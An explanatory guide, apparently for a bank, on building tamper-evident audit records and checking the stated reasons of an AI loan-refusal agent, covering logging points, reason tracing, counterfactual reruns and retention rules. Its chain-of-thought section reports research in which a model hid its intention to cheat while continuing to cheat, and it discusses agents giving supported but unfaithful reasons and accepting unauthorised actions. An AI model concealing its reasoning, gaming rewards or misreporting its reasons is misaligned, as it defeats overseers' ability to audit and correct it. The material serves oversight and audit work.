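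A missing field can also go unnoticed. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes a governance system in which a rule restricting where data may go returned "not applicable" when a call arrived without a destination, and the call was free to proceed. The log recorded this result, but a summary that counted only violations would have hidden it. Bank A should therefore store "passed", "not applicable" and "undecidable" as different results. Before launch, it should list the fields each rule needs and check that the log's design includes them. It could later use the share of rules it can decide as a test criterion.

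### Where to capture events

Code inside the agent can record the prompts, retrieved passages, memory and model output, most of which never leave the agent. But it may miss calls that bypass it, such as a network request from a script the agent wrote. It also cannot show what another system did with a request. Its biggest weakness is that a fault in the agent may also damage the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore recommends testing a log's completeness against a record that the agent does not write.

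A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, so it can block calls and record every call that passes through it, including arguments and results. Luo and Leon-Garcia produce audit events in this kind of layer so that producing them doesn't depend on how each agent is built. However, a gateway doesn't record prompts or memory unless the agent sends them, and it misses any call that takes another route.

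Shaw measured how much each place can cover by sending the same test cases to one policy service from inside the agent, from a gateway, from a network proxy and from a hook in a coding agent. The gateway used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Code inside the agent could present all 1,540 cases. The network proxy could present 1,173. It covered 831 of the 859 cases about where a call was going, but only 8 of the 336 about whose authority the call was made under, partly because an ordinary web request has no field for a chain of delegation. The MCP gateway could present only 345 cases, though most of the shortfall came from how Shaw configured the tests.

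In the 1,865 cases where Shaw could compare one of the other places with the code inside the agent, the decisions and audit records matched. The tests also exposed a defect in the hook that left a few calls without a decision record. The matches are good evidence that one policy can work in several places, but they come from a single system that Shaw built.

The systems the agent calls, such as the credit bureau and the mail service, hold the best evidence of what happened, because neither the agent nor the vendor can edit their logs. But those logs don't include calls that the gateway blocked, and they usually don't show which loan decision a request belonged to. Bank A can fix the second problem by having the agent's software attach the decision's identifier to every request.

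A builder needs all three. The gateway should produce the main log, the agent's software should add prompts, context and memory, and the called systems should provide a check. That check should cover the contents of calls as well as the decisions. In another experiment, Shaw deliberately removed the arguments from 217 calls on their way to the policy service. The decision stayed the same in 97 of them, and the tests detected the fault in those only by comparing the request the service received with the original.

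### What a gateway costs

Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a loan applicant would not notice the delay. Aegis also produces signed records, each linked to the previous one by a hash.

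Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but it also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). These false alarms could cost a bank more than the delay. If a loan decision involves ten calls and each has an independent 1.2% chance of a false alarm, about 11% of applications would trigger at least one. The true rate for a loan agent could be higher or lower, since the harmless calls were general database queries, file reads and web requests. The team that tested Aegis also built it, and they acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

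Shaw's median times were longer, ranging from 39.5 milliseconds inside the agent to 91.8 at the MCP gateway. These measurements, made on a laptop, cover the entire decision, in which two policy engines check each other and the system writes to a database before it answers. They are therefore not directly comparable with the figure for Aegis. Even at 91.8 milliseconds per call, ten calls would add less than a second.

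The bank also has to decide what happens when the gateway cannot reach a decision or write a record. A system that fails closed blocks the call, while one that fails open lets it proceed and raises an alert. Shaw's system fails open by default, which would be the wrong setting for refusal letters. Bank A has 30 days to notify an applicant, so it can wait for the gateway to recover. For an agent that freezes suspicious payments, a delay might do more harm than an incomplete record.

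### What existing research records

Ren and colleagues list ten signals that a firm should record about a trading agent. They order them from the most to the least commonly recorded in the studies they reviewed:

1. the agent's reasoning and stated confidence
2. time-stamped inputs
3. model version and configuration
4. messages between agents
5. evaluation over time, as outcomes become known
6. state and memory
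7. the link from each order to the intent and authorisation behind it
8. human intervention
9. external records, such as a broker's statement
10. replay on identical inputs

The ranking is discouraging for an auditor because the most common signal is the agent's own account, while approvals and outside confirmation are among the least common.

Their reconstruction test requires a record of five things: inputs with timestamps, the agent's reasoning, the model's version and settings, a link between each order and its purpose, and any human involvement. No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. Alpha Arena, a contest in which models traded with real money, and NextFund, a tracking platform, both recorded inputs, reasoning and the link between each order and its purpose. FinAbstain, a forecasting system, recorded inputs, reasoning and referrals to a person. Authority-Inference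 Separation, a design that takes authorisation away from the model, recorded the link between each order and its purpose, approvals and the policy version.

The result probably understates what the studies captured. A study got credit for a signal only if it used that signal as evidence, so naming the model did not count as recording its version. One person did the coding, often from summaries. The five parts also differ from the test in the survey's introduction, which lists retrieved context, tool calls and the output in place of reasoning, configuration and the link to intent. Bank A should require everything on both lists, because an agent could pass the five-part test without a log of its tool calls.

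### What OpenTelemetry covers

Many vendors will want to build the record on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* set common names for data about calls to models, agents and MCP. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent or a workflow, and executing a tool. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that recent versions have added tool definitions, details of tool calls and a span for retrieval.

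The conventions have separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that responded. If a vendor silently redirected Bank A's requests to a newer version, a difference between the two fields could reveal it.

By default, though, a trace of the loan refusal would contain little of the evidence. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, says the text of prompts and responses is recorded only if someone enables it, because it often contains personal data. The trace would show that the agent called a model and a credit-report tool, how long each call took and how much text the model processed, but not the $1,800 or the reasons in the letter.

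*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) reports that the conventions also do not require fields for the policy behind an action, the authorisation for it or the state after it. In that pilot study, example traces from Google's Vertex platform and from MCP each contained only 42.9% of the governance evidence sought. Both were published examples, and production systems can add the missing fields. Ren and colleagues note two further omissions that matter in finance: the date as of which an input was true, and the intent behind an order.

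A standard for collecting data cannot guarantee that the data will answer a particular question. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests this by removing one kind of information at a time, such as identity or provenance, and checking which faults a reviewer could still diagnose. Ren and colleagues conclude that data recorded under current conventions is much better for detecting a failure than for locating where it began. Vispute and Kadam add that nobody can, in general, faithfully rebuild an agent's reasoning from its saved state, so a vendor that wants a record of the reasoning must capture it during the run.

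OpenTelemetry is still a good way to transport the record if the vendor turns on content capture and adds its own fields for policy, approval and dates. Its conventions for agents were still under development in May 2026, and field names can change. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the field for the AI system with one for its provider. A bank that keeps records for 25 months should store the version of the conventions with each record. Otherwise, a search in 2027 may miss entries from 2025 that use older field names.

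### The objection that full recording costs too much or intrudes too far

A complete record contains a person's income, debts and credit history, often several times, because the software inserts the same report into successive prompts. Privacy laws such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. A larger log also costs more to store and exposes more data if someone steals it.

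Nian and colleagues answer that a bank can record selectively, redact, encrypt or store hashes instead of full text. This reasonably addresses cost, but they concede that they have not established which methods protect privacy while leaving enough evidence for an audit. For example, an auditor can use a hash to prove that a credit report is the one the agent used, but only if somebody still has the report.

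For a US lender, the objection is weaker than it looks because Regulation B already requires Bank A to keep the application and the information used to evaluate it. The avoidable intrusion comes from making extra copies and letting too many people read them. Bank A could store the credit report once, under strict access controls, and replace each copy in the prompts with a reference and a hash. Anyone with permission could then rebuild the exact prompt and use the hash to check that the report hasn't changed. Raza and colleagues propose producing different views of the same record, so the applicant gets a plain explanation and the auditor gets signed evidence.

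Redaction has to be based on the rules that the bank will need to check. The log can omit the applicant's account numbers, because no lending rule depends on them, but it should show that someone removed them. It has to keep the date on the car loan, because without it nobody could tell that the debt figure was outdated.

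## Trace each stated reason to its evidence and test it

The decision record shows what the loan agent received and did, but the applicant gets a letter stating reasons. Bank A has to check those reasons for evidence support and faithfulness. Evidence support means that a stated claim agrees with the evidence retained from the same run. Faithfulness means that the stated reasons are the ones that influenced the decision. A reason can be supported by evidence without being faithful, and a lender's legal duties depend on both.

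### What the law expects of a stated reason

In the United States, Regulation B still requires accurate reasons, but the CFPB has withdrawn the guidance that applied it to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) dealt with whether lenders that use AI may rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, so a compliance file should not cite either as current. The agency amended Regulation B in 2026, but the three changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programs, and none affects refusal notices.

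The official commentary, which the CFPB also publishes separately as *Comment for 1002.9*, says that a letter can fail by leaving a reason out. A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car. If one factor triggers an automatic refusal, the letter must name it. If a person judges the application, the reasons must relate to what that person reviewed. A different law requires the lender to disclose the key factors behind the applicant's credit score, but the lender cannot give those in place of the reasons for refusal. More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so an agent should not list everything unfavourable in the file in the hope of including the right one.

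European law requires more explanation. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria whose mobile phone operator had refused her a contract. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the contract would have cost €10 a month, and the operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The score the company later disclosed to the customer suggested that her credit standing was very good, so it did not explain the refusal.

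The court held that the GDPR entitles a person in this position to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A lender could not comply by sending the applicant its log of tool calls, or refuse because the system was too complex to explain. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A vendor may therefore have to show a court material that it keeps from its own clients.

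The court also suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. The bank might tell the loan applicant that the application would have met the debt limit with debts of $1,720 a month or less. That is true under the bank's policy, but it doesn't show that the agent would have approved the application. The bank can test whether it would have.

The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so a refusal that an employee genuinely decided might fall outside it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some of these cases. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what role the system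 played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general application date and does not postpone Article 86. But the rules that classify credit assessment as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation before then. A lender that already owes explanations under the GDPR gains little by waiting.

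### Splitting a rationale into claims

Rationale provenance means the recorded links from each stated reason to the data, rule or model output it is based on. Suppose the agent's rationale for the refusal was: "The applicant earns $4,000 a month. Debts take up 45% of this, which is above the 43% limit. The credit history is also short."

The first step is to split this text into claims that can be shown to be true or false. It contains three, one per sentence. If the agent had also called the application "weak overall", the bank would need to keep that remark and mark it as uncheckable, because it may be the closest the agent came to stating its real reason.

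The second step is to link each claim to its sources. A link to "the credit report" is too vague if the agent fetched two reports, so each link should identify the exact record and the entry within it. The claim about the debt ratio needs links to the income in the application, the debts in the credit report, the result of the division, and the limit in version 7 of the lending policy.

The third step is to mark any claim that lacks a source. The credit report shows 14 months of history, but no rule at Bank A defines "short", so there is no standard for judging the third claim.

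An agent that adds citations after writing its reasons can easily cite a real document that does not support the claim. It is safer for the agent's software to give every tool result an identifier and require the agent to submit its reasons in a form, with a claim, a value and an identifier in each row. An ordinary program can then reject any row whose identifier doesn't belong to this run or whose value differs from the one in the record. The form still shows only what the agent cited, which may not be what it used.

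Two existing models are useful for storing the links. PROV, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes how a piece of data came to exist. Its three basic types are entities, which are things such as a credit report; activities, such as a calculation; and agents, which are the people, organisations or programs that bear responsibility. In the loan refusal, the division *used* the income and debt figures, and the 45% *was generated by* the division. The division *was associated with* the loan agent, which *acted on behalf of* Bank A. A reviewer can follow these relations backwards from the 45% to the credit bureau, and would see if any of them led to a Bank B customer.

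PROV has no standard relation for "supports" or "contradicts", however. A claim-to-evidence graph supplies this by connecting each claim to the pieces of evidence that bear on it and labelling each connection. Ren and colleagues mention such graphs among the methods that point towards evidence strong enough for an independent review. They would accept a readable account of a decision, written after the fact, only if every statement in it cites the records it rests on. Bank A could use PROV for the history of each figure and a claim-to-evidence graph for the reasons:

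| Claim | Evidence | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income is $4,000 a month | Application | None needed | Supported |
| Debts take up 45% of income, above the 43% limit | Application, credit report, result of the division | Policy version 7, limit in force since 1 February 2025 | Supported |
| Credit history is short | Credit report, 14 months | None exists | Unresolved |

### Scoring evidence support

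Khatchadourian summarises results like these as the number of supported claims divided by the number of checkable claims. In symbols:

*F* = (1/|*C*|) × Σ 1{*g*(*c*, *E*) = supported}

*C* is the set of checkable claims, |*C*| is the number of claims in it, and *E* is the evidence retained from the run. The rule *g* tests whether the evidence supports a claim *c*. The sum adds 1 for each claim that passes and 0 otherwise.

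If the credit report in the loan refusal showed nine years of history instead of 14 months, the claims about income and the debt ratio would still hold. The claim of a short credit history would fail, because nine years is not short by any standard a lender is likely to use. Two of the three claims would have support, so *F* = 2/3.

That score depends on how the rationale is split into claims. A stricter reader could split the second sentence into four: the debts are $1,800, the ratio is 45%, the limit is 43%, and the ratio is above the limit. Five of six claims would then be supported, and the score would rise from 67% to 83% even though the letter and the evidence had not changed. The bank has to settle on one splitting rule before it compares versions of the agent.

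Vague claims cause a worse problem, because an agent could improve its score by writing vaguer reasons. With the original 14 months, the bank could treat "short" as uncheckable and leave it out, for a score of 2/2. If it counted the claim as unresolved, the score would be 2/3. The bank should therefore always report the number of uncheckable claims next to the score.

Khatchadourian describes the formula as a target and says nobody has yet validated a grader for it. Whoever implements it must decide how to treat rounding and how several pieces of evidence can jointly support one claim. If a run has no checkable claims, or its evidence is missing, the grader should report that instead of awarding full marks. Checking only that the numbers in a claim match the evidence is a poor test, because the false statement "45% is below the limit of 43%" contains the same figures as the correct one. A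 short program that compares the debt ratio with the limit would catch this error. A claim in free prose may need a person or a second language model to judge it, and the bank should check that model's judgments against human ones.

Published results offer little help in setting a pass mark. In their survey, Ren and colleagues name only two studies that test whether the retrieved evidence supports an answer. One is by Khatchadourian, who reports that the software had rewritten the logs for cases in which the decision changed between runs, leaving the tool outputs empty, so the study could not measure evidence support.

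An average is the wrong measure for an individual letter, because a letter with one false principal reason out of three misinforms the applicant whatever its score. Bank A should track *F* over thousands of decisions to notice when the agent gets worse, but it should block any letter that contains an unsupported claim.

If the check blocks a letter for citing "short credit history", the agent may delete the phrase and resubmit, and the new letter will score 2/2. If credit history was one of the principal reasons, the new letter is worse than the first because it omits a reason that Regulation B requires. The bank should keep the rejected draft and send the case to an employee if the agent drops a reason without changing its decision.

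### Why supported reasons can still be wrong

Evidence support measures whether a claim agrees with what the agent saw, which may be out of date. The claim about the debt ratio has support even if the credit report still lists a car loan that the applicant has paid off. To catch this, the bank needs a separate check on the age of each input.

The other gap is that a well-supported reason may not be the real one. If Bank A had a rule that a history of under two years is short, the 14 months in the record would count as short, all three claims would have support, and the score would be 3/3. The agent might still have refused because of the applicant's postcode and then picked two respectable reasons from the file, and the claim-to-evidence graph would look the same.

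### Change one factor and run the agent again

A bank can test for this by changing one fact in the application, keeping everything else the same and checking whether the decision changes. Khatchadourian recommends this design for future studies, with the same cases and replay conditions each time. The experimenter should also specify beforehand which decisions should stay the same and which may change, so that nobody can explain away an unwelcome result.

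Since an agent's decisions vary between runs, one rerun of each version would prove little. Suppose Bank A runs five versions of the application 100 times each, and records what the agent recommends before any policy gate intervenes. These are invented results:

| Version | Debt ratio | Credit history | Postcode | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 14 months | Original | 97 |
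| B | 40% | 14 months | Original | 28 |
| C | 45% | 9 years | Original | 96 |
| D | 40% | 9 years | Original | 27 |
| E | 40% | 14 months | Different | 6 |

Lowering the debts from $1,800 to $1,600 cuts refusals from 97 to 28, so the debt ratio strongly influences the agent, as stated in the letter. Lengthening the credit history changes the result by only one refusal in 100, which is well within chance, so "short credit history" appears to be true of the applicant but not a reason for the refusal.

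The test includes version D because version C could mislead. If an agent refuses everyone above the debt limit, changing the credit history can't get an applicant at 45% approved, even if the agent uses the history in other cases. The history can affect the result only at 40%, where the debt ratio no longer determines the decision by itself. Without version D, the bank might have wrongly removed a real reason from its letters.

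The most alarming comparison is between B and E, which differ only in the postcode. Refusals fall from 28 to 6, far more than chance would explain. The letter never mentioned the postcode, so a test that changed only the factors the agent cited would have missed this effect. Postcodes can stand in for race, so a lender with these results may be discriminating, which is more serious than sending an inaccurate letter. It makes sense to test a standard set of uncited factors, such as the postcode, the applicant's name and the order of documents in the file, on applications close to the limit.

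The altered application also has to be internally consistent. If the tester lowers the total debt but leaves the individual loans as they were, the agent may react to the contradiction. It is better to remove a loan from the credit report and let the calculator produce the new ratio.

A causal test also doesn't settle the legal question on its own. Regulation B refers to factors "actually considered", and an agent could consider a factor that made no difference to the outcome. A test performed in 2026 can't establish what influenced a particular run in March 2025 either. But if a reason has no measurable effect in hundreds of runs, the bank has weak grounds for calling it a principal reason.

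At 500 runs per application, the bank can't test every refusal. It could test a sample each quarter, focusing on marginal applicants, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or its instructions. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) provides public datasets and code for testing what a model's written reasoning reveals, including a method that makes such tests less sensitive to noise. The bank would still need to build its own loan cases.

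### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or explain what the model does. This text might seem a better guide to the real reasons than the rationale in the letter, because the model writes it before deciding.

The earlier evidence was mixed. Ren and colleagues cite research on financial classification tasks in which the inputs that models said mattered did not match those that drove their answers. In one test in the Alpha Arena trading contest, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. Ren and colleagues also point out that some trading models are trained to reason using rewards based on trading results or the structure of the text. This training shapes the reasoning, so the text is not a record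 of how the model reached its decision.

However, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), warns that this advantage may be fragile under different training methods or as models grow.

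An experiment at OpenAI illustrates that fragility. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model in training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had worked. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this kind of pressure from a monitor as one of several things that may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

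Training that involves the written reasoning does not always do so much damage. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded reasoning text during training, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. An outside reviewer judged in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The two cases suggest that the effect depends on the details of the training, which a bank using a vendor's model cannot see.

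Besides pressure on the written reasoning, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* raises a concern about latent reasoning, which a model does without writing it down. If newer models did more of it, Bank A could upgrade to a model that makes fewer mistakes on loan applications but whose reasoning text is less informative. The paper itself examines a further cause, training that rewards something other than what the developers intended.

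None of these studies tested a loan agent, so they don't show how often Bank A's agent omits a reason. But they weaken the common assurance that an agent isn't using a forbidden factor if its reasoning never mentions it.

### How much weight to give the agent's own account

The reasoning text is worth keeping because the agent sometimes states an improper reason in it. If the agent wrote that the applicant's neighbourhood had a high default rate, the bank would know to test that factor, and it might never have found the problem from the tool calls. The text is also easy to capture during the run and often impossible to recover later.

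If the reasoning text mentions the postcode, the bank has a strong reason to investigate, but the lack of a mention barely lowers the chance that the agent used it. Bank A should therefore search reasoning text for signs of trouble, but never cite their absence to an examiner as proof that a refusal was sound. It should also avoid rewarding the agent in training for reasoning that looks compliant, or rewriting its instructions until the reasoning looks that way. The experiment by Baker and colleagues shows how doing so can hide the behaviour without stopping it.

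*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. A weak monitor can miss the harm even if the model writes down everything, so an employee who skims long reasoning logs at the end of the day may add little protection.

The bank may not have the original text of the model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed vendors' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic offered the full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, depending on a setting, and for some of its models the default was nothing. A summary is a model's description of an account that may already be incomplete. The decision record should state which version the bank received, and the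 bank should check the setting before launch.

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about an agent in five levels, as an auditor would. The list below runs from the weakest to the strongest, with an example of each from the loan refusal:

1. The agent's own account, such as its rationale, reasoning text and stated confidence. They call this "management representation", an auditor's term for what a company's managers say about their own business.
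2. Internal records, such as the gateway's log of tool calls.
3. Re-performance and stress testing, such as the reruns with altered applications.
4. Inspection of the model's internal workings, which usually requires access to its weights or output probabilities. Bank A probably could not do this with a model hosted by someone else.
5. Confirmation from outside, such as the credit bureau's own copy of the report.

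They derive a design rule from the ranking. Nobody should approve any stage of an agent's work on the agent's account alone, and each stage should have at least one source from the top three levels, which the agent doesn't control.

This rule is sensible, but it ranks evidence by how far a reviewer can trust it, not by how much it reveals about the decision. The credit bureau can confirm that the applicant owed $1,800 a month on paper, but not why the agent refused. Most of the evidence about the agent's reasons comes from the third level, and the agent's own account is useful mainly because it suggests which factors to change.

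Faithful reasoning would not be enough even if the bank could guarantee it. Ren and colleagues describe a study of pricing agents in which the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. A loan agent could likewise base a decision on an unlawful reason and report that reason accurately.

### Let the policy gate supply the reasons

Bank A could avoid much of this difficulty by having the agent collect the figures and the policy gate produce both the decision and the reason. When an applicant's debt ratio is 45% and the limit is 43%, the gate refuses the application and issues a reason code for the debt ratio. A fixed template turns the code into a sentence for the letter. The stated reason is faithful to the gate's decision because the same line of code produced both. This also fits the US rule on automatic refusals, which requires the lender to name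 the specific factor.

The gate can also produce the kind of explanation that the EU Court of Justice suggested. It can calculate that the applicant would have been within the limit with $80 less in monthly debt. The bank could verify this by running the program once with the lower figure, rather than the 500 times it needed for the agent.

Writing the same rules into the agent's instructions is a poor substitute. Ren and colleagues tested Authority-Inference Separation, a design that takes authorisation away from the model. In a set of prepared attacks, a trading agent acting directly accepted all 36 unauthorised actions. An agent with the rules in its prompt still accepted 20, while the design with a separate control program accepted none and allowed all eight valid cases. A reason based on a rule that the agent can ignore is of little use. However, the test was small, and they present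 it only as a demonstration of the mechanism. It also measured whether the rules held, not whether the reasons were true.

The method works only if the gate itself makes the decision. Suppose the agent could approve some applicants above 43% as exceptions, and the gate only checked that every refused applicant was over the limit. The gate would report "debt ratio above the limit" for this applicant, which is correct but doesn't explain why the agent refused this one and made an exception for another at 45%. The real reason would lie in how the agent chose between them, so the bank would again have to test whether the agent's stated reason was faithful.

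The agent can also influence the result through the inputs. If it decides which bonuses on an applicant's payslips count as income, or whether to include the car loan, the gate will apply the limit accurately to figures that depend on the agent's judgment. Bank A should take figures directly from the credit bureau or the application where it can, and apply the factor-changing test to the values the agent has to interpret.

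Some lending decisions cannot be reduced to a few limits. A statistical scorecard can handle more factors and still generate reasons by calculation. One method the CFPB accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed. If those applicants averaged 40 points for debt ratio and 30 for credit history, and this applicant scored 15 and 28, debt ratio would be a principal reason because it is 25 points below the average. Credit history, only two points below, probably would not. A business loan that depends on the quality of a company's plans is harder to decide by calculation, so the bank may have to let the agent or an employee exercise judgement. The agent's reasons then need links to their evidence, support checks and reruns.

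For an ordinary consumer loan, the gate is the better source of reasons. In the refusal of 12 March 2025, it would have issued one reason, the debt ratio, because Bank A had no rule on credit history. The agent's remark about the short history would have stayed in the file as something to investigate. If reruns showed that the history affected the agent's recommendations, the bank would need to correct the agent, because it would be using a factor outside the lending policy.

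## Protect the records and keep them long enough

An examiner who opens Bank A's file in November 2026 can check the stated reasons only if the file still exists and nobody has changed it since March 2025. Without anyone noticing, an engineer at the vendor could edit an old database entry, or an automatic clean-up could delete the prompts after a few months. Tamper-evident storage lets a reviewer detect a later change or deletion. To keep the clean-up from deleting records too early, the bank has to choose a retention period, and the laws that apply set very different minimums.

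### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Level | Protection | Effect on the record of the loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An engineer can change the debt figure and nobody can tell |
| 1 | Append-only | The storage system refuses to delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Each entry carries a hash that depends on the entry before it, so an edit breaks a link |
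| 3 | Signed | A digital signature lets an outsider check the entries without relying on the vendor's system |

Only two of the earlier approaches surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Latency is a poor reason to leave it out, since the Aegis gateway reaches level 3 while adding only milliseconds to each tool call.

### Altering one entry in a hash chain

A hash, or short fingerprint, is always the same for the same data, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share one. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, give the usual formula for a chain:

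*h*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *c*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each hash depends on the entry's content and the previous hash. The three entries below are from the loan refusal, with invented four-character hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses 0000 as the previous hash.

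| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41, credit report fetched, debts $1,800 | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 10:43, letter blocked, review missing | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
| 3 | 11:20, employee approved the letter | 9c07 | e52b |

Suppose someone at the vendor wants to hide that the agent tried to send the letter without a review, and changes entry 2 to "letter allowed". An auditor recomputes the hash of entry 2 from the altered text and 3fa1, and gets 41d8. The stored hash is still 9c07, so the check on entry 2 fails.

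The person could also overwrite entry 2's stored hash with 41d8. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 would fail because its stored hash depends on entry 2's original hash, 9c07. To repair that, the person would have to replace the hashes of entry 3 and every later entry in the log.

| What the person changes | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
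| Text of entry 2 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Text and hash of entry 2 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Text of entry 2, hashes of entries 2 and 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### Why the operator can rebuild the chain

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of a hash chain. Anyone who controls the whole log can change an old entry and recompute everything after it. An ordinary computer can do this for a million short entries in seconds, and the rebuilt chain passes every internal check. A hash chain on its own therefore protects against someone who can reach only part of the log, but not against the vendor that runs the log.

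Signatures help if the private key is held by someone who doesn't control the log servers. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. An engineer without the private key can rebuild the hashes but not the signatures. If the vendor keeps the private key on the same servers as the log, however, whoever controls those servers can sign the rebuilt chain too. A separate signing service that holds the key and signs each position in the log only once is safer.

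Outside timestamps are another way to detect a rebuilt chain. At midnight on 12 March 2025, the vendor sends the latest hash and the number of entries to an independent timestamping service, which signs both with the time. If the vendor rebuilds the chain in October 2026, the entry at that position will have a different hash from the one in the timestamp. The entry count also reveals whether the vendor has deleted the newest entries, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. Changes made before midnight would still go unnoticed, so the interval between timestamps should be short.

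Bank A could receive the hashes, which would protect it against the vendor. But the examiner may suspect the bank too, since both companies would benefit from a file that shows fewer problems. A timestamp from a service that neither company controls is better evidence. The four-level scale doesn't capture this difference, so a level 2 log with outside timestamps can be more trustworthy than a level 3 log whose operator holds the signing key.

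These methods can detect only changes made after they are applied. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an existing log doesn't show that it was unaltered before the signature. If the vendor introduced signing in June 2025, the signatures wouldn't reveal changes made to the record of the March refusal before then. The methods also can't correct a false entry or reveal an event that the software never logged. They detect damage but can't undo it, so the bank needs a second copy from which to restore the original.

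### Proving that one record belongs to a large log

Checking a single refusal against the latest hash of a chain is slow, because the auditor needs every later entry. In a shared log, some of those entries may belong to other banks.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until a single root hash remains. With four records, the root is *H*(*H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)), where each *h* is now the hash of one record. To prove that record 2 belongs to the tree, the vendor supplies the record, *h*₁ and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with a copy from a timestamping service, without seeing the contents of the other three records.

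Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Roy and Singh propose Merkle trees for agents that negotiate insurance and purchasing deals, and periodically publish the root hash on a public blockchain so that outsiders can verify it. A bank doesn't need a blockchain for this if a timestamping service it trusts holds the root. An investigator can use the proof to confirm that a record is in the log, but not that the vendor has handed over every record about the applicant.

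### How long the law requires

The section on regulators described which rules apply to whom. Their retention periods differ by years:

| Rule | What the organisation must keep | Minimum period | Must it still exist after 20 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, consumer credit | Application, information used to evaluate it, notice and reasons | 25 months | Yes |
| Regulation B, business credit | The same | 12 months, or 60 days for some applications | No |
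| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months | Not under the minimum alone |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Records that brokers must make | Three or six years, depending on the record | Yes |
| HIPAA security rule | Security policies and required documentation | Six years | Yes |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Audit trails of electronic records | As long as the underlying record | Depends on the record |

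#### Regulation B

The 25 months apply only to consumer credit. Under the CFPB's rule, a lender must keep a business applicant's file for 12 months. The minimum falls to 60 days if the business had revenue above $1 million in its previous fiscal year or applied for trade credit, unless it asks in writing within those 60 days for the reasons for the decision or asks the lender to keep the records. If the refused applicant had been a business of that size, Bank A could have deleted the file in May 2025. A vendor that serves both consumers and businesses would do better to apply the consumer period to every file than to rely on its software to classify each case correctly.

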